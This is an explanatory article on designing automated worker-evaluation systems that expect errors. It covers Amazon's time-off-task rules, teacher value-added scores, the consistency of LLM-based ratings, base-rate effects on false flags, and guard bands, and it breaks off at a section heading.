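# Designing automated workplace evaluation on the assumption that it will err: slack, human review and appeals

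## What does it mean to design an evaluation system on the assumption that it will err?

Automated evaluation is the use of software to turn data about a worker into a score, rating or flag that can lead to a consequence such as a bonus, a written warning or dismissal. It is one part of algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of a manager's job of assigning, monitoring, evaluating and disciplining work. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the term "algorithmic management" to 2015 research on ride-hailing platforms by Lee and colleagues, and finds that the practice has since spread to conventional workplaces.

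Some of the software's judgements are wrong. It may flag a worker who meets a standard (a false flag) or fail to flag one who doesn't (a missed case). A designer who expects such errors to continue can limit their effects on people. Slack is tolerance or spare capacity that the designer deliberately leaves in the system so that an error does not immediately have consequences. Deferral is a rule that has the system pass a case to a person instead of acting on it. Override is that person's power to replace the system's result, and an appeal is a worker's request that someone re-examine a result and correct it if it is wrong.

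### One warehouse, four stages

Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in Staten Island, New York, shows where each of these takes effect. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) tell the site's managers how to handle "time off task", or TOT. The campaign group Foxglove put the document online in 2023. It is undated, but its reliance on single-day totals suggests that it predates a policy change Amazon announced in June 2021.

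The process starts with a measurement. Software picks out every gap of at least five minutes in which a worker is away from the direct work process. It then adds the gaps into a score, the day's off-task total. Before any warning, 12 minutes come off that total for stand-up meetings and 17 for each of two paid breaks, 46 minutes in all. The result meets a threshold at 30, 60 or 120 minutes, and the consequence depends on the threshold and on the worker's record over the previous twelve months:

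| Off-task total in one day | Clean record | First written warning on file | Final written warning on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker with a clean record might have a raw total of 78 minutes, of which 32 remain after the deductions. That is enough for a first written warning. But if a conveyor stopped for eight of those 32 minutes, the worker's own idle time was 24 minutes, which is within the standard, and the warning would be a mistake. After three such days within a year, the worker would lose the job.

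This is a chain of if-then rules and needs no artificial intelligence. Riso and colleagues describe this type of system as relatively easy to audit.

The measurement itself allows some slack, because gaps under five minutes do not count. How much this protects workers depends on how the rule treats a gap just over the limit. If the whole gap counts, as the wording implies, six gaps of 5 minutes 10 seconds score 31 minutes, while six gaps of 4 minutes 50 seconds score zero, even though they add up to 29 minutes of idleness. The limit can also be set higher. In France, Amazon's "idle time" indicator starts at ten minutes. The French data protection authority, CNIL, ruled even that too intrusive, as its *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains, but the country's highest administrative court disagreed in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M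 over warehouse monitoring*, the court found the indicator proportionate because shorter pauses do not trigger it.

The threshold adds more slack. The first 29 minutes after deductions bring no warning, and a worker who stays under an hour has to exceed 29 minutes on three separate days before dismissal. This is a buffer, a fixed allowance (here of minutes and then of incidents) between the target and the consequence.

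The JFK8 tool defers to managers instead of issuing warnings itself. It shows them who has the most off-task time, and on every shift each manager must approach the "top offender" for what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation. If the worker's total is high enough for a final warning or dismissal, the manager must bring in human resources and the worker writes a statement. If the conversation reveals a "true barrier", such as a fault in the labour tracking, the manager can override the tool by deducting the time. The manager may then move on to the next highest offender. This design is odd, because a ranking always has somebody at the top, however good the shift was.

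The appeal is the last step, after the warning. Eligible workers can appeal certain disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers. Agency temps and anyone with under 90 days of continuous employment are not eligible. Some lawmakers now want workers to have a legal right to such an appeal. A convention that the International Labour Organization adopted in June 2026 provides for human review when a platform's software suspends or dismisses a worker, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*.

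JFK8, then, had all four protections on paper, but the guidelines give some reason to doubt that they worked. Managers have to finish the conversation and deliver the warning by the end of the worker's next scheduled shift, which leaves little time to check a maintenance log. Accounts of how much people decided at Amazon also conflict. Digital Trends quoted a letter stating that the company's productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors, while Amazon flatly denied that a machine could fire anyone. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* adds the company's claim that supervisors could override the process. Both sides could be describing the same software, since a system can generate a warning automatically and still let a supervisor stop it.

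A supervisor's discretion does not always favour the worker either. Riso and colleagues summarise Cheon and Erickson's (2025) ethnography of Amazon warehouses, which found that workers were monitored by both an algorithm and managers. The managers' views of a worker's attitude and work ethic shaped what happened next.

Amazon defended the policy by saying it rarely led to dismissal. Gurley reports in *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers* that the company said under 1 percent of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or for missing rate requirements. Even if the figure is right, it excludes warnings and does not show how many of the dismissals were mistakes.

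### Two design stances

The two broad ways to respond to mistakes in an evaluation system are to make the score accurate enough to act on, or to accept that some errors will remain and limit the effect of each one.

Amazon's change of June 2021 looks like the first. In *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer*, Clark told US operations staff that the company would now average time off task over a longer period, for "more signal and less noise". If the error in a daily total has a standard deviation of σ minutes, and errors on different days are independent, the error in an average over n days has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is 12 minutes, the standard deviation for a five-day average is about 5.4 minutes.

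Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from day to day. A workstation that logs people out every afternoon will add the same false minutes to a five-day average as to a daily total. More accurate timing would not fix a deeper problem, which is inferring from "logged off" that someone was "wasting time", the phrase in the JFK8 warning template. Clark's own message lists a talk with a manager, a process issue, a work imbalance and a mechanical failure as legitimate reasons for logging off, and in each case the software may time the gap perfectly.

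The second stance starts from the errors that are left. Let E be the number of errors that would each produce an undeserved warning if nothing stood in the way. Slack absorbs a share s of them. People catch a share d of the rest before the warning goes out, and appeals reverse a share a of the warnings that remain. The number of undeserved warnings that stand is

U = E × (1 − s) × (1 − d) × (1 − a).

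Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation system makes 250 errors a year. If slack absorbs half, 125 remain. If managers catch 40 percent of those, 75 workers receive a warning they did not deserve. If one in four of these workers appeals, and the appeal panel reverses four out of five of the undeserved warnings it hears, then a is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, and 60 warnings stand. A designer who relied on accuracy alone would have to prevent 76 percent of the original errors to do as well. The example also shows that an appeal panel can correct most of the undeserved warnings it hears and still leave most undeserved warnings in place, because few of the workers appeal.

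The protections have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A more generous threshold misses more real failures. Managers' time is expensive, and managers who have the power to excuse wrongly accused workers can also use it to excuse their friends. An employer might also treat an appeal panel as a reason not to fix a bad measure. That would be perverse, because halving E halves U whatever the other terms are. The two stances are compatible, and the 2021 change arguably belongs to both, because an average over several days is a better estimate and also keeps one bad day from leading to a warning.

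How far a designer should rely on the second stance depends largely on the consequences of the score. Clark describes the metric's main purpose as finding problems with tools and processes, with identifying under-performing employees second. When the metric is used for its main purpose, a wrong score leads to a short conversation. At JFK8 the same score could end a worker's job, so it needs many more safeguards there.

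The thinking behind the second stance predates the software. Jay Galbraith, an organisation theorist, argued in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974) that uncertain work produces exceptions, which go up the hierarchy until they overload it. One remedy is to process more information. Another is to create slack resources, such as later delivery dates or larger stocks, so that fewer exceptions arise. Galbraith was clear that an organisation that uses slack accepts a lower level of performance. A 30-minute allowance works the same way in a warehouse, because the manager never has to hear about most short stoppages.

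The sociologist Charles Perrow approached slack through the study of industrial disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system tightly coupled when it has no slack or buffer between its parts, so that what happens in one directly affects the next. Designers of such systems have to build in buffers beforehand, because operators have little room to improvise once something fails. An evaluation system is tightly coupled in this sense if a score triggers a dismissal without human review. Saurin and Werle's *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (2017) later combined the two lines of thought for safety research, treating slack as a way to cope with variability where people and technology work together. All three works concern organisations and accidents in general, so they offer a reason to build slack into employee evaluation but no evidence that it works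 there.

### How common such evaluation is

The best-known figures come from a survey in 2024 by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) report in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. Interviewers telephoned 6,047 managers in six countries, at firms with 20 or more employees, and asked which of 15 kinds of tool their firms provided. A later policy brief by the OECD separates the tools that evaluate workers from those that instruct or monitor them:

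| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any type | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Much of the 79 percent figure for Europe thus comes from software that assigns schedules and tasks. Even the 35 percent figure overstates the share of firms where software can get a worker into trouble, because "evaluate" includes setting targets and keeping leaderboards. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms had a tool to sanction poor performance and 23 percent had one to reward good performance.

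These figures also come from managers describing what their firms provide, and the definition is broad enough to include collecting data without processing it. Other surveys give lower numbers. Riso and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European establishments in which 7 percent used digital technology to monitor workers' performance or behaviour. In a survey of workers the same year, 18 percent in the EU said that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent. In a third survey, 7 percent said that an automatic system could cancel their shifts on the basis of ratings. Software that disciplines people is therefore a minority practice in Europe, but not a rare one. Among the OECD's managers whose firms used the tools, the most common concern, at 28 percent, was unclear accountability when a decision was wrong.

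### Trust, fairness and reliance

Employers often justify human review and appeals by saying that these processes build trust. This is separate from the claim that they correct errors, and testing it requires careful wording.

*Smart Tech is all Around us* (Weibel, Schafheitle and van der Werff, 2023) uses a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of another party. That willingness is a choice, while perceived fairness is a judgement about treatment. Researchers usually separate the fairness of an outcome from procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge the way a decision was made. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output.

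Trust, reliance and perceived fairness do not always go together. A JFK8 worker who hurries back from the toilet because of the five-minute rule may do so because he needs the wages, not because he trusts the system. A manager who signs whatever the tool produces relies on it heavily, but perhaps only because the deadline is the next shift. A worker who loses an appeal may think the panel fair and still expect the company to treat her badly next month. So an experiment in which people rate a described procedure as fair is not evidence that employees would make themselves vulnerable to an employer that used it. Nor can researchers infer trust or perceived fairness from how often people follow a system's advice. Trust in the employer is also different from trust in the software. Weibel and colleagues write about trust in the employer, which a worker may have while thinking the software useless.

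They also argue that employees mostly trust an established employer by habit, until small surprises from workplace technology make them notice how exposed they are and start looking for signs of whether the employer means well. The paper doesn't test this theory, but being wrongly flagged could well be such a surprise. If so, a protection that workers can see, like an appeal panel, might win back some trust even if it corrects few errors. Adding a few minutes of tolerance to the threshold could prevent far more errors, but the workers it spared might never know.

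## How do automated evaluations of workers go wrong, and how often?

Wrong evaluations have at least six causes, which need different remedies. The simplest is a false record. Zhuang Zhenhua, a food delivery rider in China, delivered a meal on time and marked the job complete in the app of Meituan, a large delivery platform. A glitch recorded him as late, and an automatic penalty took half his earnings. Seow and Zhang, who reported his case for the news agency AFP in 2021, also quote Meituan's claim that riders can contest unfair fines, but another rider, Chen Mingqiang, told them it was "useless to complain".

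An accurate record can still count against the wrong person. A rider named Liu told AFP that his delivery time included the time the restaurant took to prepare the food. If the kitchen runs ten minutes behind, the system correctly records a late order, but the rider is not at fault. Liu added that the system made it hard to refuse orders from slow restaurants. Meituan replied that it estimates the time for each journey in four ways, allows the longest estimate and includes a buffer. That protects a rider from a slow kitchen only if the spare time exceeds the kitchen's delay.

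Sometimes the software lacks a fact that would change how people interpret a score. Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade in Washington, DC, had excellent ratings from classroom observers but lost her job over a low score for her pupils' progress in tests. According to Education Week (2012), more than half of her pupils had come from another elementary school, and some teachers in the city were at risk of receiving pupils whose earlier scores were falsely high. Such pupils will seem to fall back under their next teacher, however good she is. Whether this explains Wysocki's score is unproven, but a model that treats earlier scores as accurate cannot account for the possibility that they were inflated.

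An evaluation based on too few observations can be wrong even when every record is right. The average American class has between 16 and 24 pupils, so a few pupils having a bad morning can change a teacher's result. American RadioWorks' *Testing Teachers* cites a study in San Diego in which 13 percent of the teachers with the smallest test-score gains in one year had the largest gains the next. Few teachers improve that much over a summer, so chance probably explains much of the change.

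Automated evaluations can also go wrong by scoring a proxy that doesn't fully capture the job. Eric Hanushek, an economist, told American RadioWorks that test scores "are not the whole range of things that we care about" in pupils' development. The National Education Policy Center reports that teachers in Houston alleged the district judged them by tests that did not match the curriculum they had to teach. If so, a teacher could lower her score by teaching what the district required.

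### Scores from language models

The remaining cause is inconsistent scoring by large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A model that rates a report or transcript may give the same text a different rating the next time.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a paper on customer feedback, ran the same prompt three times on 11,020 texts. The model gave 80.9 percent of them the same score every time, and 99.9 percent of the paired scores were within a point of each other. That is very stable by most standards, but about one text in five still received at least one different score, and a single point matters if it separates a pass from a warning.

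An employer may not be able to remove this variation. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) found that with "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, at zero, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent but GPT-4 was not. The paper advises anyone who uses such scoring to run a fixed set of responses through the model in each scoring period. Because the responses stay the same, a change in their scores means the model has changed.

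A model can also give consistent scores that are wrong. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) had several models grade student essays three times each. Their errors hardly changed between runs, but their scores correlated only weakly with those of human graders. In one run, Claude 3.5's correlation was 0.05, which is close to no relationship.

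Those results come from student essays and models that are now old. Results for work outputs are better. *From Text to Insight* (2026), published in *Personnel Psychology*, tested five models on 744 pieces of knowledge work. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus of outside experts, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of other human evaluators. But that means the model's and experts' ratings share only about 38 percent of their variance, so they can still disagree considerably about any one person's work.

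It also matters whether an evaluation tends to rate workers too high or too low. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to place each S&P 500 chief executive, one at a time, in a fifth of the group based on performance in 2024. The model put 0.2 percent in the bottom fifth, where by definition 20 percent belong, so it found at most one in a hundred of the weakest performers. Rating five executives at once raised the figure to 0.8 percent. Human managers are lenient in the same way, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model's leniency comes from the human writing it was trained on. An employer who used such ratings to find poor performers would miss many of them and wrongly flag few other workers.

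The leniency largely disappeared when the model had firm numbers to work with. Rilke and Sliwka took data from an earlier experiment in which online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Raters saw a worker's result on one page, plus the average and spread for all workers, and had to estimate the percentage correct across all ten. Human raters gave about 10 points more when they knew that the rating set the worker's bonus. The model did not, and its ratings were closer to the truth than theirs, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one. They followed this line almost exactly:

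rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page seen).

A worker who got 30 percent on that page therefore received a rating of 36, about halfway between that score and the overall average of 42.5. One page is weak evidence, so pulling the estimate toward the average is close to the best anyone could do with it. The rating will still be too low for a good worker who did badly on one page.

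All these findings come from research exercises in which nobody's pay or job depended on the model's rating. None of them measures the error rate of appraisals that employers use.

### The best-measured case: scoring teachers by their pupils' tests

The best evidence on this is older and comes from American schools. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores (Education Week, 2017). Many districts used value-added models, which try to isolate a teacher's contribution by comparing the growth in her pupils' scores with that of other pupils.

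Houston used a product called EVAAS, from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how it worked. The software compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the grade or course, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error.

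An index from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average growth. A teacher was rated "below" from −2 up to −1 and "well below" under −2. Dividing by the standard error creates a guard band, a margin that widens with the measurement's known uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard error is right, a teacher whose true effect is exactly average still has about a 16 percent chance of being rated "below" or "well below", including about a 2 percent chance of being rated "well below".

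Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, estimated how often such models misjudge upper elementary school teachers. They simulated a system that compares each teacher with the district average and flags those whose difference from it is statistically significant. A Type I error is flagging a teacher who is really average, and a Type II error is failing to flag one who really differs from average.

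| Years of test data | Type I and Type II error rates |
|---|---|
| One | about 35% |
| Three | about 25% |

Their summary also gives lower error rates, of 10 and 20 percent, for all teachers at risk of misclassification, presumably because many of them are far enough from the cut-off to be easy to classify.

The improvement from one year to three is about what averaging alone would produce. If the cut-off lies midway between an average teacher and a low performer, and errors are independent from year to year, both error rates after n years equal Φ(−c√n). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c is the distance from either teacher to the cut-off, in standard deviations of one year's error. A one-year rate of 35 percent implies that c is about 0.385, which gives a three-year rate of 25 percent. Reducing both rates to 10 percent would take about eleven years of data. A district can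 hardly wait that long to decide whether to renew a contract, and the teacher may have changed a good deal by then.

Those rates cover only statistical noise, but scores can also be miscalculated. *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that 44 teachers in Washington, DC, received the wrong overall rating because the district's contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, made a mistake in calculating value-added scores for 2012–13. The 44 were 10 percent of the teachers with value-added scores. Jason Kamras, the district's head of human capital, stressed that the whole workforce numbered 4,000, but most of them had no such score. Half of the wrong ratings were too low and half too high. One teacher had been fired, and the district said it was trying to reinstate that person.

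In an email that Education Week (2013) quotes, Kamras blamed "a programming error" by the vendor. The district corrected the 22 ratings that were too low and paid the bonuses that went with the higher ones, but chose not to penalize the 22 teachers whose ratings were too high.

Washington's mistake came to light, but Houston's teachers had no way to find mistakes in their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district admitted that it neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this a "house-of-cards fragility", because a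 teacher could confirm her own score only by checking the data behind all the others.

In 2012 Houston's school district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of teachers with "ineffective" ratings, which it defined by their value-added scores. The district argued that the score was just one factor a hearing officer might consider. Given the retention goal, Smith found it hard to believe that an officer could disregard the score.

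His May 2017 ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. He let the procedural due process claim go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected the other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for policy, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. He also distinguished between whether the vendor had run its own formula properly on the right data and whether the resulting score was a good measure of teaching. The due process claim concerned only the calculation.

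The ruling was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled later that year. Houston had already told the court that it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and was no longer using a value-added model, although it was still considering its options. These episodes are evidence only about the systems Houston and Washington used in the 2010s.

### Why most flags can be wrong

To work out how many of its flags are wrong, an employer needs to know both the system's error rates and how many workers really fall below the standard.

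Suppose an automated system evaluates 10,000 workers, 300 of whom fall below the required standard. If it flags 90 percent of those 300 and 5 percent of the other 9,700, it correctly flags 270 workers, misses 30 and wrongly flags 485. That makes 755 flags, of which 64 percent are false.

In general, let b be the share of workers below standard, c the share of those whom the system catches, and f the share of the others whom it wrongly flags. Then

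share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + cb].

The next table keeps c at 90 percent and f at 5 percent, and changes only b:

| Workers below standard | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 300 (3%) | 270 | 485 | 64% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 33% |

The same software's flags are thus much less reliable in a workforce where nearly everyone does the job properly. Overall accuracy hides this. In the 3 percent case, the system classifies about 95 percent of workers correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify about 97 percent correctly. To bring the share of wrong flags down to 10 percent, the employer would have to cut false flags from 485 to 30, or about 0.3 percent of the workers who meet the standard.

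Schochet and Chiang's error rates for three years of data can make most flags wrong when few teachers are low performers. If 10 percent of teachers are low performers, the rest are exactly average and both error rates are 25 percent, an evaluation of 10,000 teachers would produce 750 correct flags and 2,250 false ones, so three in four flags would be wrong. The real share would probably be lower, because many of the remaining teachers are better than average and so less likely to be flagged.

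False flags accumulate when evaluations are repeated. If a monthly evaluation wrongly flags 5 percent of the workers who meet the standard, and its errors are independent, a worker who always meets the standard has a 46 percent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. If the errors instead have a fixed cause, such as a faulty scanner at one workstation, fewer workers will be wrongly flagged, but the same ones will be flagged repeatedly.

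### What can be inferred without published error rates

Few employers publish error rates for the systems that evaluate their staff. Some, like Houston, have none to publish because they have never checked for errors.

An employer can estimate the minimum number of errors from the number of flags. If it flags 755 people but no more than 300 could plausibly fall below the standard, at least 455 of the flags must be wrong. Another way is to score the same work twice. Whenever the two runs disagree, at least one score is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the rate of disagreement. In the customer-feedback study, pairs of runs disagreed 13 percent of the time, so at least 6.5 percent of the scores were wrong, whatever the right ones were. The true figure could be far higher, because two runs can make the same mistake. Overturn rates, the share of appealed decisions that an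 employer reverses, cover only the workers who appealed.

An employer with access to the records can do better by checking a random sample. If it investigates 100 of the 755 flags and finds that 64 are wrong, it can be fairly confident that between about 55 and 73 percent of all the flags are wrong. Missed cases are much harder to find this way. In the example, 30 of the 9,245 unflagged workers are missed cases, so a random sample of 100 has about a 72 percent chance of containing none.

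Any such audit also needs someone who can say what the right answer was. That is feasible when the question is whether a conveyor stopped for eight minutes, but harder for softer skills. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of human experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of calibration, their agreement was only between 0.45 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. If an auditor and such a model disagree about how well an employee handled a conflict, the auditor may be wrong.

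## How much slack should a performance threshold contain?

An employer can build slack into a performance threshold in five ways. It can average a worker's results over a longer period. It can act only when the result falls below the target by more than the likely measurement error, a margin called a guard band. It can exclude time that the worker doesn't control, and it can allow a number of incidents before any consequence. It can also escalate consequences in steps, starting with one it can reverse if the flag proves false. Each method suits a different kind of error, so most employers will need more than one.

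### Averages and guard bands

Suppose a warehouse expects 100 units an hour. A worker's measured rate varies from week to week around her true rate, with a standard deviation of 8, because some weeks bring heavier parcels or longer walks. If this variation follows a bell curve, a worker whose true rate is 104 will score below 100 in 31 percent of weeks, although she meets the standard. If the variation is also independent from week to week, she has a 99 percent chance of at least one such score in twelve weeks.

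Averaging four weeks halves the standard deviation to 4 and cuts her chance of a false flag to 16 percent per check. But a worker whose true rate is exactly 100 will still score below the target half the time.

Testing laboratories face the same difficulty with products that are close to a legal or technical limit. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2022), a laboratory that simply compares its reading with the limit can have up to a 50 percent chance of a wrong verdict when the reading is on or near the limit. An appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains why a simple pass mark cannot be a valid decision rule by itself.

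Laboratories address this with a guard band. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), from the calibration company Morehouse, defines it as the interval between the tolerance limit, which the item has to meet, and the acceptance limit, at which the laboratory changes its verdict. The international guide on the subject, JCGM 106, published by OIML as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), describes two kinds. In guarded acceptance, the laboratory makes the acceptance limit stricter than the requirement, so that an item that passes very probably meets the requirement. An employer deciding whether to discipline someone needs the other kind, guarded rejection, which makes the limit more lenient so that an item that fails very probably falls short of the requirement.

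Applied to a worker, the rule is to act only if the average falls below

T − k × σ/√n,

where T is the target, σ is the standard deviation of one measurement, n is the number of measurements in the average, and k sets how strong the evidence has to be. The average for a worker whose true rate is exactly T has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the chance that it falls below this limit is Φ(−k), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An employer willing to flag such a worker in at most 5 percent of checks needs a k of 1.645. In the example, the limit is then 100 − 1.645 × 8/√4, or 93.4.

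The next table gives the chance of a flag at each check for workers with four different true rates:

| Rule | 104 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, limit 100 | 31% | 50% | 73% | 89% |
| Four-week average, limit 100 | 16% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Four-week average, limit 96 (k = 1) | 2% | 16% | 60% | 93% |
| Four-week average, limit 93.4 (k = 1.645) | 0.4% | 5% | 35% | 80% |

The guard band reduces the chance of a false flag for the worker at 104 from 16 percent to 0.4 percent. But the system then catches a worker at 90 in 80 percent of checks, compared with 89 percent under the weekly rule. Flagging him takes about five weeks on average under the four-week rule with the guard band, compared with a little over one week under the weekly rule.

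A narrower band can give a better trade-off. With k at 1, the four-week rule does better than the weekly rule for both of these workers, flagging the one at 104 far less often and the one at 90 slightly more often. It does worse only for people just below the standard, such as the worker at 95.

More data would allow an employer to have few false flags and few missed cases. To flag a share Φ(k′) of the workers whose true rate is d units below the target, while keeping the guard band at k, it needs

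n = ((k + k′) × σ/d)²

weeks of data. If both k and k′ are 1.645, so that each kind of error occurs in no more than 5 percent of checks, finding someone who is 10 units below the target takes seven weeks. Finding someone who is 5 units below takes 28. An employer that claims to identify slightly slow workers within a month, with measurements this noisy, must be flagging many people wrongly or missing many slow ones.

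### When the errors don't cancel out

All these figures assume that one week's error has no bearing on the next. That is often false, because a worker may spend a month in the same awkward aisle or on the same faulty scanner. If the correlation between any two weeks' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

With ρ at 0.5, the four-week average has a standard deviation of 6.3 instead of 4. The worker at 104 has a 4.7 percent chance of a false flag at each check, more than ten times what the employer expected. The employer could widen the guard band to allow for this, but the limit would drop to 89.6 and the system would flag a worker at 90 less than half the time.

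The problem is worse when the error is the same every week. Suppose a conveyor stops for four hours of every 40-hour week, and the worker at 104 cannot work while it is stopped. She handles 3,744 units in the remaining 36 hours, which the software divides by 40 to get 93.6 an hour. A weekly check with a limit of 100 would flag her 79 percent of the time. A four-week average would raise that to 95 percent, because it removes the random variation that sometimes raised her score to the limit. Even with the guard band, she would be flagged 48 percent of the time.

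The measurement standard rules out this situation by assumption. OIML takes it for granted that the measurer has already corrected for every significant systematic effect that he or she recognises. An employer that borrows the guard band should therefore first exclude time that the worker doesn't control:

rate = units handled ÷ (hours on shift − hours excluded).

Dividing 3,744 by 36 gives the correct figure of 104, and no averaging is necessary to get there.

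JFK8 excluded time in this way by deducting some automatically and letting managers excuse a "true barrier", but at least some warehouses counted much else as time off task. Privacy International's *Amazon workers required to account for every minute* lists toilet visits, conversations with colleagues and going to the wrong floor.

An automatic exclusion is safer than one that depends on a conversation, because a worker may not know why her scanner logged her out three hours earlier or remember how long the conveyor stood still. If the employer connects its maintenance records to the scoring software, nobody has to remember. But this only works for causes that leave a record, so some conversations will always be necessary.

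These procedures only partly apply to workers. ISO/IEC's (2012) edition of the same guide restricts them to items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, such as a gauge block or a grocery scale. A worker's pace changes. If an employer estimates σ from the variation in her weekly results, it will mix measurement error with real changes in her work, and the resulting guard band may be too wide. A guard band also can't help if units per hour is a poor measure of the job.

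### Allowing incidents before a consequence

The employer could also count bad weeks instead of averaging scores, for example by acting only if a worker scores below 100 in four consecutive weeks. The chance of that in any given four weeks is 0.9 percent for the worker at 104 and 64 percent for the worker at 90. The four-week average with its guard band does better on both, at 0.4 and 80 percent. Counting discards information because it treats a score of 99 the same as a score of 70.

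The same crudeness is an advantage when the software makes a very large mistake. If a scanner fault gives the worker at 104 a score of 40 for one week and her other three scores are accurate, her average is 88, low enough to flag her. Under the counting rule, she would have only one bad week and would not be flagged. An employer that expects occasional gross errors may want to act only when a worker fails both rules.

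An allowance protects workers less the longer incidents stay on file. At JFK8 they stayed on file for a year, and a third incident in that time meant dismissal. Suppose that a worker's real idle time never reaches the 30-minute threshold, but that each shift has an independent 1 percent chance of a fault pushing her recorded total over it, and that no manager notices. Over 200 shifts she has about a 32 percent chance of being dismissed for three false incidents. If her record were cleared every 50 shifts, the chance over the same period would fall to about 5 percent. Counting incidents over a longer period therefore exposes workers to more random error, even though averaging their results over a longer period tends to protect them from it.

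Amazon's guidelines also call for firing a worker who receives two final warnings, or six documented write-ups in total, within twelve months. A worker could therefore reach the limit through a mix of minor write-ups, some of which might be false.

### Starting with a step that can be undone

Graduated consequences limit the harm a flag does rather than the number of flags. They work best if the first step is reversible, so that the employer can cancel it and leave the worker no worse off. A conversation or an offer of training comes close. A warning on file is only partly reversible, and dismissal is harder to reverse because the worker may lose her home before the employer discovers its mistake.

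JFK8's process began with a conversation, but each warning made the penalty for the next incident harsher. If the earlier warnings were false, they had used up the worker's protection against the next error. Two hours off task in a single day bypassed these steps altogether. An employer could recheck the earlier incidents before each escalation. When a single day's record would bypass the steps, it could suspend the worker on full pay while it investigates.

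Steps also help determine how wide the guard band should be, because the right width depends on what a flag leads to. ISO/IEC explains that limits can be chosen to balance the risk of rejecting good items against the risk of accepting bad ones. For an employer, these risks are false flags and missed cases.

In a workforce of 1,000 where 970 people have a true rate of 104 and 30 have a true rate of 90, a four-week average with no guard band would produce about 154 false flags and 30 correct ones per check. With a limit of 93.4, it would produce about 4 false flags and 24 correct ones. The guard band would therefore prevent about 150 false flags but miss about six more cases. If a false flag does as much harm as a missed case, the guard band would prevent far more harm than it causes.

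The limit with the lowest expected cost can be calculated. It is the point at which lowering the limit a little further would add as much harm from missed cases as it would save in false flags. In this workforce it is

L = 97 − (16/14) × ln(970F/30M),

where F is the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a missed case. The 97 is midway between the two groups' rates, 16 is the variance of the four-week average, and 14 is the distance between the groups. If the two errors are equally costly, L is 93.0, very close to the limit that the 5 percent rule gave.

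How much slack a threshold should contain depends on what happens to workers who fall below it. For a friendly conversation, a false flag might do a tenth as much harm as a missed case, which puts the threshold at 95.7. For a written warning, it might do five times as much harm, which puts the threshold at 91.2. At each check, the first threshold would lead to about 18 unnecessary conversations, and the second to fewer than one undeserved warning. About 28 of the 30 slow workers would have the conversation, and 18 or 19 would score low enough for the warning. These thresholds are only rough, because real workforces don't divide cleanly into two groups and the relative harms are a matter of judgement. But an employer that uses one threshold for both conversations and warnings has almost certainly set it wrongly for at least one of them.

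### Amazon's longer averages

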